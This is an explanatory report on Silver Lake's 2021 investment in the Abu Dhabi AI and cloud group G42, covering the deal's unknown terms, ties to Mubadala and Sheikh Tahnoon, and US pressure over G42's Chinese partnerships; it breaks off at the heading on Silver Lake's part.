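# Silver Lake's 2021 investment in the Abu Dhabi AI group G42

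## Silver Lake, G42 and their ties before the deal

On 14 April 2021 Silver Lake, an American private-equity firm that specialises in technology, announced a "substantial investment" in Group 42 Holding, an artificial-intelligence and cloud-computing group in Abu Dhabi that trades as G42. Newspapers put the sum at about $800 million, and Egon Durban, one of Silver Lake's two chief executives, joined G42's board. Abu Dhabi is the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, belongs to its ruling family and is the UAE's national security adviser. Three years after the deal, Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42 under conditions that the US government had helped to shape. In the eighteen months before Silver Lake's investment, the firm and Abu Dhabi's rulers had gone into business together several times.

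### G42 in early 2021

Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that reviewed the company's corporate records in 2023. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had studied in the United States and been chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a Virginia software company. In 2015 he became head of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter. Reuters journalists found that DarkMatter had hired former American intelligence officials to develop a system later used to spy on opponents of the Emirati government. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee say Xiao renounced his US citizenship.

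G42 sold computing power and data analysis to large organisations, many of them arms of the state. Silver Lake (2021) and G42 listed three lines of business when they announced the deal: AI research, cloud computing (renting out processing and storage over a network), and applications for industries including health, finance, oil, aviation and sport. Its health work had gained public attention fastest. G42 worked with Abu Dhabi's Department of Health on Covid-19 testing and vaccination, and ran a late-stage vaccine trial with a Chinese state-owned drugmaker. Its supercomputer, Artemis, which G42 said in late 2020 was the 31st most powerful in the world, processed data for a national project to read the population's genomes. G42 bought the mapping business Bayanat in January 2020. That September, it became the first UAE company to open an office in Israel, just after the two countries signed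 the Abraham Accords and established diplomatic relations.

It was hard to find out at the time who owned G42. In *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*, published by Reuters in November 2020, Cornwell noted that G42's executives had told reporters the company was privately owned but declined to name the owners. An answer came in 2022, after G42 bought shares in vTv Therapeutics, an American drug developer. US securities law requires large shareholders to disclose who is behind them. The resulting filing, which vTv keeps on its investor pages, lists a holding company named RGH1 as G42's majority shareholder and Tahnoon as RGH1's "ultimate beneficial owner", meaning the person at the end of the chain of companies.

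That filing was made about a year after Silver Lake's investment, so it does not establish who held which shares in April 2021. But Tahnoon had founded the company and chaired it throughout, and the outside investors known to have come in by 2022 held minority stakes, so he very likely controlled it in 2021.

G42 is formally a private company, but "state-linked" is a fair description, mainly because its controlling owner holds a senior government post. Tahnoon had been national security adviser since February 2016. He is a brother of Mohamed bin Zayed, who in 2021 was crown prince of Abu Dhabi and ran the country in practice. The Indian news site ThePrint wrote that Mohamed had entrusted Tahnoon with the country's most sensitive foreign-policy files and a large business portfolio. If the government wanted something from G42, such as access to customers' data, the official making the request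 might also be the chairman deciding whether to agree, and outsiders would have little chance of seeing the request. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that has studied G42, told The Wire China that the concern is whether any capability partners supply serves only the company or intelligence purposes as well.

In December 2019, before Silver Lake invested, the New York Times reported that the UAE government was using ToTok, a messaging app that G42 and Xiao had helped to create, to spy on the people who installed it.

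A royal chairman is weak evidence that an Emirati company does intelligence work, because members of the ruling family head much of Abu Dhabi's large-scale business. *Doing Business with Sheikh Tahnoon*, from the newsletter Whale Hunting, counted G42 as one of four conglomerates under the sheikh, some state-owned and some private, and "intermixed" with one another. The concern about G42 rests instead on the particular office Tahnoon holds and on the company's business of collecting and analysing data on a national scale.

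### Silver Lake and the private-equity business

A private-equity firm pools investors' money in funds and uses it to buy stakes in businesses, which it hopes to sell later at a profit. The investors are mostly institutions, such as pension funds and insurers. They receive their fund's gains after the firm takes its share, typically a yearly fee and a portion of the profits. An outsider can either invest in a fund, which gives exposure to the companies it owns, or buy a stake in the firm itself, which gives a share of the firm's income from managing investors' money. Abu Dhabi did both with Silver Lake in 2020, and news reports did not always distinguish between the two.

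Silver Lake started in 1999 to invest in mature technology companies, leaving start-ups to venture capitalists. Its best-known deal is the $24.4 billion buyout of the computer maker Dell, which it made with Michael Dell in 2013. Durban and Greg Mondre became joint chief executives in December 2019. In January 2021 the firm raised $20 billion for its sixth main fund. When the G42 deal was announced, it reported more than $79 billion in assets under management and committed capital (money investors have promised but may not yet have paid in).

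Silver Lake often buys only part of a company, as it did with Airbnb and Twitter in 2020. The post-money valuation in such a deal is the value of the whole company just after the new money comes in. It equals the sum invested divided by the share bought, so paying $100 million for a tenth of a company implies a post-money valuation of $1 billion. This calculation misleads if the investor has bought something better than ordinary shares, such as structured equity. Structured equity has added protections, like a fixed return or first claim on the company's assets if things go wrong, so the investor may accept a higher headline price. Silver Lake has a separate line of funds, Alpine, for structured equity and debt.

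### The agreement with Mubadala

Mubadala Investment Company is a sovereign wealth fund. According to its profile at the IFSWF, the international association of such funds, a 2017 law created it by combining older state holdings into one company owned solely by the government of Abu Dhabi. In 2020 it managed about $232 billion. Mubadala's *2019 Annual Review* lists Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon's brother, as chairman. Khaldoon Al Mubarak ran the fund as managing director and chief executive.

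On 30 September 2020 Mubadala and Silver Lake (2020) announced two transactions. In the first, Mubadala committed $2 billion to a new strategy managed by Silver Lake, which would have 25 years to invest the money. Buyout funds typically have about ten, according to Reuters' *Mubadala to invest $2 billion in US private equity firm Silver Lake* (2020). The longer period lets a manager hold a company through several business cycles without being forced to sell when a fund closes. Silver Lake could invest in any country, any industry and any mix of debt and equity, including deals "outside the mandates of our existing funds". It later called the $2 billion a "seed investment", which suggests that it hoped to bring in other backers too. The sum was about 3% of the roughly $60 billion that the firm then managed.

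In the second transaction, Mubadala bought a minority stake in Silver Lake itself from Dyal Capital Partners. Dyal, a unit of the American asset manager Neuberger Berman, specialises in owning small stakes in investment firms. Neither side disclosed the stake's size or price, and press reports of the size differ by a factor of two.

When Dyal first invested in July 2016, Silver Lake (2016) described Dyal's holding as a passive, non-voting interest of less than 10%. In 2020 the parties announced that Dyal would keep "roughly half of its original investment", which implies that Mubadala bought less than about 5%. This assumes that Mubadala was the only buyer and that Dyal's share had changed little since 2016, and nothing in the announcement suggests otherwise.

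SWFI's *Mubadala Ties Up 25-Year Strategy with Silver Lake Partners* (2020) accordingly gives Mubadala's share as "less than 5%". Bloomberg's report, which Bumfrey (2020) reposted as *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala Buys Stake in Silver Lake, to Invest $2 Billion*, gives "about 5%". That is the top of the range, and unless Bloomberg's reporters had a private figure, the true share could be much smaller. If Dyal had started with 6%, for example, Mubadala would have ended up with 3%. The trade magazine CIO's *Mubadala Puts $2 Billion into Silver Lake for 25-Year Strategy* gives "less than 10%", which is true but imprecise, because 10% was the upper limit on Dyal's original stake and Dyal sold only half of it.

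Dyal's 2016 investment was a primary transaction, meaning its money went to Silver Lake, which used it to expand. Mubadala's purchase was a secondary transaction, so the price went to Dyal, and Silver Lake's new cash was the $2 billion for the strategy. Dyal's stake had carried no vote, and neither firm announced that the sale added one, so Mubadala probably had no formal say in which companies Silver Lake bought. If Mubadala had influence, it more likely came from being a very large client that had just backed a product no other investor had yet funded.

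### Earlier dealings, and the City Football Group question

In their September 2020 announcement, Mubadala and Silver Lake named three companies in which they had already worked together: the entertainment group Endeavor, Alphabet's driverless-car company Waymo, and the Indian telecoms and internet business Jio Platforms. Funds Global MENA's *Mubadala buys stake in Silver Lake* described the alliance as part of a growing bond between Al Mubarak and Durban.

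Before any of this, in November 2019, Silver Lake agreed to invest $500 million in City Football Group, the Abu Dhabi-owned parent of Manchester City and several other football clubs. In terms of ownership, this deal was separate from those that preceded the G42 investment. The group's majority owner was Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of Tahnoon's brothers, who held it through his own investment company. Mubadala was not the seller, G42 had no part in the deal, and Silver Lake and Mubadala left the football group off their 2020 list of joint investments.

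The people involved, however, were almost all the same. Al Mubarak was chairman of City Football Group as well as chief executive of Mubadala, and Mansour was then Mubadala's vice chairman (he became chairman in 2023). The football investment gave Durban's firm a working relationship with the man who would sign the 2020 agreement ten months later, so it is reasonable to count it as background.

### Mubadala on both sides

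The remaining link came in November 2020, when Mubadala transferred two of its technology companies, Injazat and Khazna, to G42 in return for a minority stake. Injazat provided cloud and cyber-security services. Khazna ran wholesale data centres, where large customers rent space, power and cooling for their own machines. Al Mubarak said that Mubadala had "incubated" both. Neither party disclosed the size of the stake or the value they had put on the two businesses, and it is unclear whether any cash changed hands. Until then G42 had bought in expertise and software, but it now owned data centres that the state had spent a decade building up. The transfer also made "private" a less complete description of G42, since the government of Abu Dhabi had become a part-owner through Mubadala.

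By April 2021, Mubadala owned part of both Silver Lake and G42. Al Mubarak sat on G42's board with Tahnoon, Xiao and Jassem Al Zaabi, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance. Durban was about to join the same board.

Mubadala's interest in Silver Lake was too small to give it much of a stake in the outcome. If, for illustration, Silver Lake doubled an $800 million investment and kept a fifth of the gain, the firm would earn $160 million, and an owner of 5% of the firm would receive $8 million, a small sum for a fund of Mubadala's size. Mubadala's shares in G42 probably mattered more. A high price from a respected American buyer would raise the apparent value of those shares and of Tahnoon's. But Silver Lake had to answer to its other investors, who would bear the loss if it overpaid, and no public document shows that Mubadala asked for the deal or set its price. Still, the cross-holding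 makes the price somewhat weaker evidence of what G42 was worth than a price between unconnected parties would have been.

Some of the $2 billion may have gone into G42 through the 25-year strategy, which would mean that Silver Lake's investment included money that originally came from the government of Abu Dhabi. Silver Lake did not name the fund it was using in its April 2021 announcement. The 25-year strategy would have suited the purchase well, because it could invest in any country and was not bound by the limits of Silver Lake's other funds.

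## What Silver Lake paid and what it received

Silver Lake and G42 said in their joint press release that the terms of the investment were private. Apart from Durban's board seat and a general plan to spend the money on growth, everything publicly known about the deal comes from unnamed sources in newspaper reports or from Silver Lake's later descriptions of its holdings.

| Term | What outsiders know | Basis |
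|---|---|---|
| Board seat | One, for Durban | Company announcement |
| Use of the money | Growth in the UAE and international markets | Company announcement |
| Sum | About $800 million | Newspapers' unnamed sources |
| Size of the stake | Less than half of G42 | Newspapers' unnamed sources; no public percentage |
| Silver Lake funds involved | Silver Lake Partners and Alpine | Silver Lake's website; no public split between them |
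| Type of shares | Nothing | No disclosure |
| Veto rights and rights to sell | Nothing | No disclosure |

### The price

The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times both reported that Silver Lake paid about $800 million. Darasha (2021), who quoted both newspapers in a report for the Middle Eastern business news service Zawya, noted that G42 had not disclosed the price or the size of Silver Lake's stake. PE Insights carried a version of the story from the trade publication Private Equity News, which attributed the details to "people familiar with the matter". Private Equity News had the same owner as the Journal, so its article probably does not count as a third confirmation.

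The $800 million figure is probably about right. The Journal and the Financial Times compete for this kind of story, so each had reason to check the number, though both may have spoken to the same person. Local reporters had no firmer figure, and The National, an Abu Dhabi daily, took the sum from the Journal in *Silver Lake invests in Abu Dhabi’s AI and cloud computing company G42*. Later writers have sometimes treated it as official. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* lists the $800 million as a rare case of G42 disclosing an investment in its own shares, but G42 did not disclose the amount in April 2021.

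The money could have gone to G42 or, as when Mubadala bought Dyal's shares, to an existing owner. Silver Lake and G42 said the "proceeds" would help the company expand, so G42 very likely issued new shares for at least part of the sum. An existing owner could still have sold some shares in the same deal.

### What the missing percentage hides

Without the size of the stake, $800 million is a poor guide to what Silver Lake thought G42 was worth. If the money bought 5% of the company, the post-money valuation was $16 billion. If it bought 10%, the valuation was $8 billion, and if it bought 20%, $4 billion. Subtracting the new cash gives the value of the business before the investment, which would be $15.2 billion, $7.2 billion or $3.2 billion. The imprecision in "about $800 million" matters much less. If Silver Lake actually paid $750 million or $850 million for 10% of G42, the post-money valuation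 would be $7.5 billion or $8.5 billion.

If Silver Lake bought ordinary, newly issued shares, the reports of a minority stake imply a minimum value for G42, though there is no comparable maximum. Paying $800 million for less than half of the company means the whole was worth more than $1.6 billion. The true figure was probably well above this, because Tahnoon's holding company had a majority in 2022 and Mubadala also owned shares.

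Two G42 subsidiaries later sold shares to the public in Abu Dhabi, so they are an obvious place to look for the percentage. Zawya's *Bayanat AI PLC, a G42 company, announces offer price per share* (2022) reports that Bayanat, the mapping business, offered 22.22% of its shares and expected to raise about 628 million dirhams. That implies a value of roughly 2.83 billion dirhams, or $770 million, for the whole company. G42 was to keep 77%. When the data-analysis company Presight offered 24.24% of its shares in March 2023, Presight (2023) announced that G42 would remain the majority shareholder. At the offer price, all of Presight was worth about 7.5 billion dirhams, or $2 billion.

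These figures show how much of its subsidiaries G42 owned, but the size of Silver Lake's stake in G42 is still missing. The figures are also little help in estimating G42's value in 2021, because the sales came eighteen months to two years after Silver Lake's purchase and covered only parts of the group.

American public pension funds are another possible source, because they publish papers about the private-equity funds they invest in. New Jersey's are fairly detailed. *Private Equity Investment* (Khan, 2024), a memo proposing that the state invest in Silver Lake's seventh main fund, gives results for the earlier funds. By June 2023 the sixth fund had returned 3.5% a year after fees. Its holdings and past payouts together came to 1.1 times what investors had put in, but investors had received only about a tenth of their money back in cash. The results cover each fund as a whole, so other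 investments could mask a large gain or loss on G42.

### The funds and the type of shares

Silver Lake's online portfolio entry, *G42*, dates the investment to 2021 and lists it under "Silver Lake Partners & Alpine". Silver Lake Partners is the firm's main line of buyout funds, and Alpine is its line for structured equity and debt. In April 2026, Silver Lake still described G42 as a current investment.

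The entry does not list Long Term Capital, the 25-year Silver Lake strategy that Mubadala had backed with $2 billion. This makes it less likely that Abu Dhabi's own money helped pay for the G42 stake. However, the public list may be incomplete, because Silver Lake says on its main portfolio page that several of its funds may hold the same company, and asks visitors to write in for details of Long Term Capital's investments.

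Silver Lake has not named the numbered funds it used. Silver Lake Partners VI is the best guess for the buyout part, because the firm had finished raising it three months earlier and needed to invest $20 billion. The size of the investment also fits. Amon (2020) reported in another New Jersey memo, *Proposed Investment in Silver Lake Partners VI, L.P*, that the fund would make 15 to 25 investments and initially put between $400 million and $1.25 billion into each.

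According to Amon's memo, New Jersey proposed to commit up to $100 million of pension money to Fund VI, which would be 0.5% of a $20 billion fund. If the state committed the full amount and Fund VI supplied all $800 million, about $4 million of that pension money went into G42. Silver Lake would take 20% of the fund's profits once investors had earned 8% a year, plus an annual fee of 1.5% of committed capital in the early years.

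Alpine's involvement is relevant to what kind of shares Silver Lake bought. PE Hub reported that the firm had collected about $2.5 billion for the first Alpine fund. According to a Silver Lake regulatory filing that PE Hub quoted, the fund would take non-controlling stakes, mostly in protected forms such as preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares for dividends and repayment, and convertible securities, which the holder can exchange for ordinary shares. It could also buy warrants, which give a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Silver Lake expected to hold each investment for two to five years or more, with "a lower risk of principal loss than a traditional private equity investment". According to Buyouts' *Silver Lake eyes $4bn for sophomore structured equity effort*, the firm sought $4 billion for a second Alpine fund. An $800 million purchase would have used a fifth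 of that, so Alpine probably supplied the smaller part of the G42 money.

To see how such protection changes the valuation, suppose Silver Lake paid $800 million for preferred shares that it could exchange for 10% of G42. If G42's owners sold the company, Silver Lake could instead choose to take back its $800 million before anyone else received anything. Dividing the price by the percentage gives $8 billion, as before. If the company later sold for $4 billion, a holder of 10% in ordinary shares would get $400 million, while Silver Lake would get its $800 million back. If the company sold for $16 billion, Silver Lake would exchange its preferred shares and collect $1.6 billion. An investor will pay extra for shares that gain fully from a success and lose nothing in a moderate failure, so $8 billion would overstate what the same investor would have paid for ordinary shares.

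The Alpine label makes it more likely than not, but not certain, that at least some of the $800 million bought protected equity of this sort. Silver Lake describes Alpine as only "generally" downside-protected, and Alpine could have added money to the holding after 2021, since the portfolio entry gives one starting year for both lines. The Silver Lake Partners part may not be ordinary shares either, because New Jersey's memo lists "structured minority investments" among the deals Fund VI would seek.

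### Later deals with Abu Dhabi

Silver Lake kept doing business with G42 and its affiliates after 2021. In October 2022 it became a cornerstone investor in Bayanat's share sale, alongside the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company. Cornerstone investors commit to buying shares in advance, which reassures other buyers that there is demand. Both firms paid the same price as the public, 1.10 dirhams a share. According to Zawya, this was Silver Lake's first investment in a company listing on Abu Dhabi's stock exchange.

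A bigger opportunity came in 2025 at Khazna, the data-centre company that Mubadala had transferred to G42. In October 2021 Khazna had combined with the data centres of e&, the Emirati telecoms group formerly called Etisalat. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna Data Centers confirms fresh funding from MGX and Silver Lake* notes that the merger made Khazna the UAE's largest data-centre provider. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* reports that e& agreed in February 2025 to sell its 40% stake for $2.2 billion. G42 was the buyer, and the price implies a value of $5.5 billion for all of Khazna.

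On 26 March 2025, Khazna Data Centers announced MGX and Silver Lake as new minority shareholders (*Khazna welcomes MGX and Silver Lake as strategic minority investors*, 2025). MGX is an AI investment fund that Mubadala and G42 helped to found in 2024. G42 kept its majority. The $2.2 billion is what G42 paid e&, not the size of Silver Lake's investment. Silver Lake's online entry *Khazna Data Centers* lists the strategy as "Silver Lake Partners & Alpine", the same as for G42, so the firm has used this pair of fund lines for at least two holdings in the group. Silver Lake now owns part of Khazna both directly and through its shares in G42, so both holdings will suffer if data centres in Abu Dhabi do badly.

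In September 2025 the Abu Dhabi fund MGX also invested in the American chipmaker Altera alongside Silver Lake, which led the deal. This time the money went from Abu Dhabi to an American company.

These deals suggest that Silver Lake gained more from the relationship than its shares in G42. It is hard to judge how much the 2021 investment contributed to them. Silver Lake and Mubadala had already invested together in several companies by 2020, and Altera might have attracted MGX anyway. The investment is more likely to have helped with the Bayanat and Khazna deals, because G42 controlled both companies and Durban was on G42's board when they brought Silver Lake in.

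### Durban on G42's board

Durban worked in investment banking at Morgan Stanley before joining Silver Lake in 1999 as a founding principal. He later set up the firm's London office and ran it from 2005 to 2010. Motorola Solutions' *Egon P. Durban*, a biography online in April 2024, lists nine companies where he was then a director, including G42 and Dell. Three of the others, City Football Group, Endeavor and Waymo, also had Abu Dhabi investors. G42 was getting a director who had long experience of large technology companies but also many other commitments.

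His statement on the deal was entirely favourable. He praised Tahnoon's "visionary leadership" and the management team under Xiao, and called G42 "a globally respected technology leader". He attributed its growth to work with "large-scale clients" on difficult technical problems. He did not mention that many of those clients were arms of the state, or the ToTok allegations, which were then sixteen months old. Executives rarely criticise a company in the press release announcing their investment, so these omissions are weak evidence about what Silver Lake found when it examined G42. He also said his firm built companies "in partnership with founders and management teams", which fits an investor that expected Tahnoon and Xiao to stay in charge.

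As a director, Durban can normally see confidential accounts and plans, question managers and vote. Silver Lake and G42 listed five directors in April 2021, including him, but the list may have been incomplete. One vote in five cannot pass or block a proposal. The other four directors all came from G42 or the Abu Dhabi state. Tahnoon was very likely the controlling shareholder, and a controlling shareholder can usually replace directors who oppose him.

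Silver Lake might have more power by contract, since minority investors often negotiate a veto over steps such as issuing new shares, taking on heavy debt or selling a main business. If Silver Lake has such rights in G42, it has not disclosed them. Durban also had some informal influence, at least at first. Middle East AI News describes Silver Lake as G42's first American investor, and his public resignation would have embarrassed a company hoping to attract others.

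He was still a director more than four and a half years later. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's account of the board's meeting at the end of 2025 lists all five directors from the 2021 announcement, along with Martin Edelman, an American lawyer, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had obtained a seat with its own investment. The directors reviewed the year, discussed expanding G42's computing capacity and its use of AI agents, and "reaffirmed" their confidence in the company's management. The media office attributed these actions to the board as a whole.

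No public source shows Durban changing a decision at G42, or trying to. But private companies seldom publish how their directors voted or what they argued about, so the public record would look much the same whether he pressed Tahnoon and Xiao hard in private or simply approved what they proposed.

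## G42's China ties and the American response

The US government had concerns about G42 before Silver Lake invested in 2021. The US embassy in Abu Dhabi had advised against using the company's Covid-19 tests a year before the deal, and newspapers had reported that advice six months before the deal. These early warnings were narrow. The sustained effort to make G42 choose between American and Chinese partners began when Silver Lake was already a shareholder, and most of the well-known American moves against G42's Chinese ties, from White House talks to a congressional letter, date from 2023 and 2024.

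### What was public before April 2021

The ToTok allegations of December 2019 were mainly about spying by the UAE. According to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019), the New York Times's sources were American officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Soon afterwards the Associated Press (AP), in a story carried by the Canadian news site iNFOnews, reported that a public company register in Abu Dhabi named G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder. The app's records had disappeared from the register's website after suspicions emerged, and came back after an AP journalist asked about them. The registry blamed a "data migration" problem.

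The Wire China reports that ToTok used technology from a Chinese company, Beijing Yeecall. This does not show that China's government could read ToTok messages. For an investor, the more obvious worry was whether customers could trust G42 with their data.

The Nevada episode was directly about China. In March 2020 BGI Group, a Shenzhen company that is the world's largest genetic-sequencing company, set up a Covid-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with G42. South China Morning Post's *Chinese genetic firm BGI raises White House ire* reports that BGI built the centre in 14 days and could handle tens of thousands of tests a day there. The UAE then proposed a similar laboratory in Nevada, and G42 donated 250,000 test kits to the state during a nationwide shortage.

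On 20 April 2020 William Puff, a Homeland Security attaché at the embassy, wrote to Nevada officials that the State Department's guidance was to decline. "The embassy has concerns with G42's relationship with the Chinese government and BGI," he wrote, and said it was also worried about patients' privacy. The governor's office told the hospital to stop using the equipment the same day. AP obtained the emails through a public records request and published the story in October 2020. The Las Vegas Review-Journal ran it under the headline *Nevada warned not to use Chinese COVID tests*.

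Little public evidence supported the warning. Puff also wrote that the tests' accuracy was closer to 60% than the 90% G42 claimed, but gave no support for the figure. American intelligence agencies had said that foreign powers could exploit test samples, again without public evidence. BGI said it had no access to patients' samples or data, and US regulators had authorised its tests for emergency use. The hospital used 20,000 of G42's specimen-collection kits, but it never used the 250,000 test kits, which its spokesman said were incompatible with its system. Nothing in AP's account suggests that any Nevadan's sample reached BGI.

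G42 ran its vaccine trial with Sinopharm, a Chinese company, and the two formed a joint venture to manufacture the vaccine for the Middle East. Silver Lake almost certainly knew about G42's partnerships with BGI and Sinopharm, because both were public and the pandemic work was one of G42's main achievements. When Silver Lake and G42 announced the investment, they praised G42's "scalable diagnostics" and a "successful nationwide vaccine rollout" without naming either Chinese company.

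With $800 million at stake, Silver Lake could have paid a thorough investigator to find more of G42's ties to China before it invested in 2021. Xiao's previous company, Pegasus, agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms-equipment maker that the Trump administration later blacklisted. In 2019 G42 invested in two Chinese companies, the 3D-printing firm HeyGears and the online retailer Jollychic. The Wire China pieced some of these ties together from corporate records in 2023.

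Still, the embassy had advised one state against one company's tests. The emails that AP quoted contained no instruction to American companies to stop selling to G42 or to avoid investing in it. Silver Lake had good reason to expect that G42's Chinese ties might become a problem with Washington, but there is no sign that it ignored an instruction.

### From private warnings to public pressure

American concern may have grown sharply in 2022, although the public did not learn why until October 2025. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarises a Financial Times report from that month. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had supplied technology to Huawei, including software to optimise missiles' flight, and that China had used the technology to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles. It was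 unclear whether G42 knew about the military use.

This is the most serious allegation against G42, and it remains unproven. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls G42's involvement "unconfirmed", even though the think tank used the report to argue for tighter controls on exports to the Gulf. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee describe the technology as American, while Middle East Eye describes it as G42's and adds that the UAE may not have broken any laws. If G42 supplied American software, it did what US officials most feared. If it supplied software it had developed independently, the case would show that it was willing to supply Huawei, but not that American technology had leaked. Middle East Eye dates the intelligence but not the transfer, so it is unclear whether Silver Lake was a shareholder at the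 time.

In June 2023 Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42's work with companies such as Huawei. The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner* reports that the talks continued in Washington and Abu Dhabi, and that participants included the CIA's director, William Burns, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Americans urged G42 to cut its Chinese ties and brought up possible sanctions. The CIA also compiled a classified profile of Xiao.

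The CIA also sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted with advanced American technology, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. He examined G42's leadership, partnerships and security practices. Emirati officials came to rely on him to learn what Washington wanted the company to change.

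The New York Times made the dispute public on 27 November 2023, less than six weeks after G42 announced a partnership with OpenAI. American officials told the newspaper that advanced technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. They were uneasy that Huawei had helped build G42's computing infrastructure. Two officials also described warnings in intelligence reports that G42's Chinese partnerships could give the Chinese government the genetic data of millions of Americans and others.

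Xiao was on stage at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days later. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, writes that Xiao had seen the article but not finished it. Xiao said G42 made sure no sensitive information leaked from its American data-centre link. He then conceded that the difficulty comes "when data or models get to your clients", because the company no longer has the same control. The Americans had a similar worry, since some of G42's partners were Chinese.

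By the following week his position was much firmer. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, and said G42 would phase out hardware from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data-centre equipment. His reasons, quoted in Confino (2023), *‘We cannot work with both sides’*, were commercial. He said G42 could not deepen its relationship with American partners while doing much more with its Chinese ones, and that in AI the Chinese were "not leaders in this domain". He did not accept that the earlier partnerships had been a security risk.

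### The request to blacklist G42

On 3 January 2024, four weeks after Xiao's announcement, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Raimondo. He asked the Commerce Department to examine whether G42 and 13 named subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. Judging by their names, ten of the 13 are in mainland China or Hong Kong, including five DarkMatter companies and Beijing Yeecall, which supplied ToTok's technology. The other three are G42's AI research institute Inception, its data-analysis business Presight and its vaccine business Hayat Biotech.

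Gallagher's central argument was about diversion, in which goods sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. An American company that wants to sell powerful servers to Huawei needs a licence, which it will probably not get, because Huawei is on the Entity List. It can sell the same servers to G42, which is not on the list, unless some other rule forbids it. G42 also does business with Huawei. If G42 passes the servers on, Huawei gets the equipment that Commerce meant to deny it, and the American seller may never find out.

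G42 could rent Huawei time on the servers over the internet without moving them from Abu Dhabi. It could also do the work itself. Gallagher warned that G42 could provide the analytical capacity for BGI "to exploit the data it has collected from American citizens". Remote access is harder to police than shipping, because customs officers have nothing to inspect and the true customer can hide behind another company. In July 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that critics still feared China could end up renting G42's computing power.

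If G42 had been on the Entity List, American companies would have needed a licence to send it the specified goods, starting with the first sale. Commerce could have refused the licence or attached conditions.

The letter makes a good case that G42 had the opportunity to divert technology. It names American suppliers, including Microsoft and Dell, and Chinese partners that were already on the list. But it does not identify any shipment or cloud contract through which controlled American technology reached those partners. Much of its evidence comes from newspapers, and the committee did not attach the documents it said it had reviewed on Xiao's network of companies. Whether the opportunity alone justified a listing depends on how much one trusts G42. Supporters of a listing could say that diversion is hard to detect, so waiting for proof means acting too late. But a listing would have cut off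 a company that had just promised to leave its Chinese suppliers, which might have sent it back to them.

On 11 January G42 "categorically" denied the alleged connections to China's government and military (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*). It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese entities and called them standard practice among global technology companies. It also said its policy on advanced technologies since 2022 had been to side with its American partners and avoid Chinese companies.

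That last claim is hard to reconcile with what G42 did in 2023. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, notes that G42 partnered with BGI again that March on the UAE's national genome programme. The Wire China found that G42's new $10 billion investment fund, 42X, took a $100 million stake that year in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and hired a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com to run its Shanghai office. Genome sequencing with BGI is clearly a technology partnership, though G42 could argue that a small shareholding in ByteDance is not. A weaker version of the claim is more believable, because a G42 executive told the New York Times that the company had been talking to Microsoft since late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure.

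Commerce did not put G42 on the Entity List. Raimondo had been negotiating with the Emiratis before Gallagher wrote to her, and her department continued to do so. According to The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024), the department helped broker Microsoft's investment that April, which Raimondo said was partly meant to bring the UAE out of China's "camp". Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded that he had "serious concerns" about whether her department was protecting advanced American technology.

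The Washington Institute's analysts judged that targeting all of G42 would have been a "nonstarter" because the company was important to the UAE's AI plans and close to the country's rulers. They thought pressure from Congress and the White House had worked well together. The letter's effect is hard to isolate. It could not have prompted the decision on Huawei, which Xiao had announced a month earlier, but it may have hastened G42's next step.

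### How far G42 withdrew

In February 2024 G42 said its investment arm had sold all its holdings in Chinese companies, including the ByteDance stake. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reports that Gallagher welcomed the news on the grounds that "there is no such thing as a private company in China".

The Senate Banking Committee's minority staff say that, according to press reports, G42 moved its Chinese business holdings to a new investment firm to try to obscure its ties to Beijing. If that firm also answered to Tahnoon, the move would have taken the holdings off G42's accounts but left them under his control. Even a genuine sale would have done little to prevent diversion, because owning ByteDance shares does not give ByteDance access to G42's servers, and a company with no Chinese shares can still rent computing power to a Chinese customer.

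Removing Huawei's equipment addressed the security concern more directly than selling shares did, because a supplier that installs and maintains a data centre's hardware may be able to see the data that passes through it. It also took longer. Xiao had promised in December 2023 to phase out purchases from Huawei, but in May 2024 The Circuit, citing Politico, still reported only that G42 had "signaled a willingness" to replace its existing Chinese hardware. FDD reports that the Biden administration held up Microsoft's investment until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks.

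In July 2024, Gallagher's committee warned in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* that the partnership could still open a "backdoor" to China. It called for an official intelligence assessment before the government let the deal go ahead.

### Silver Lake's part

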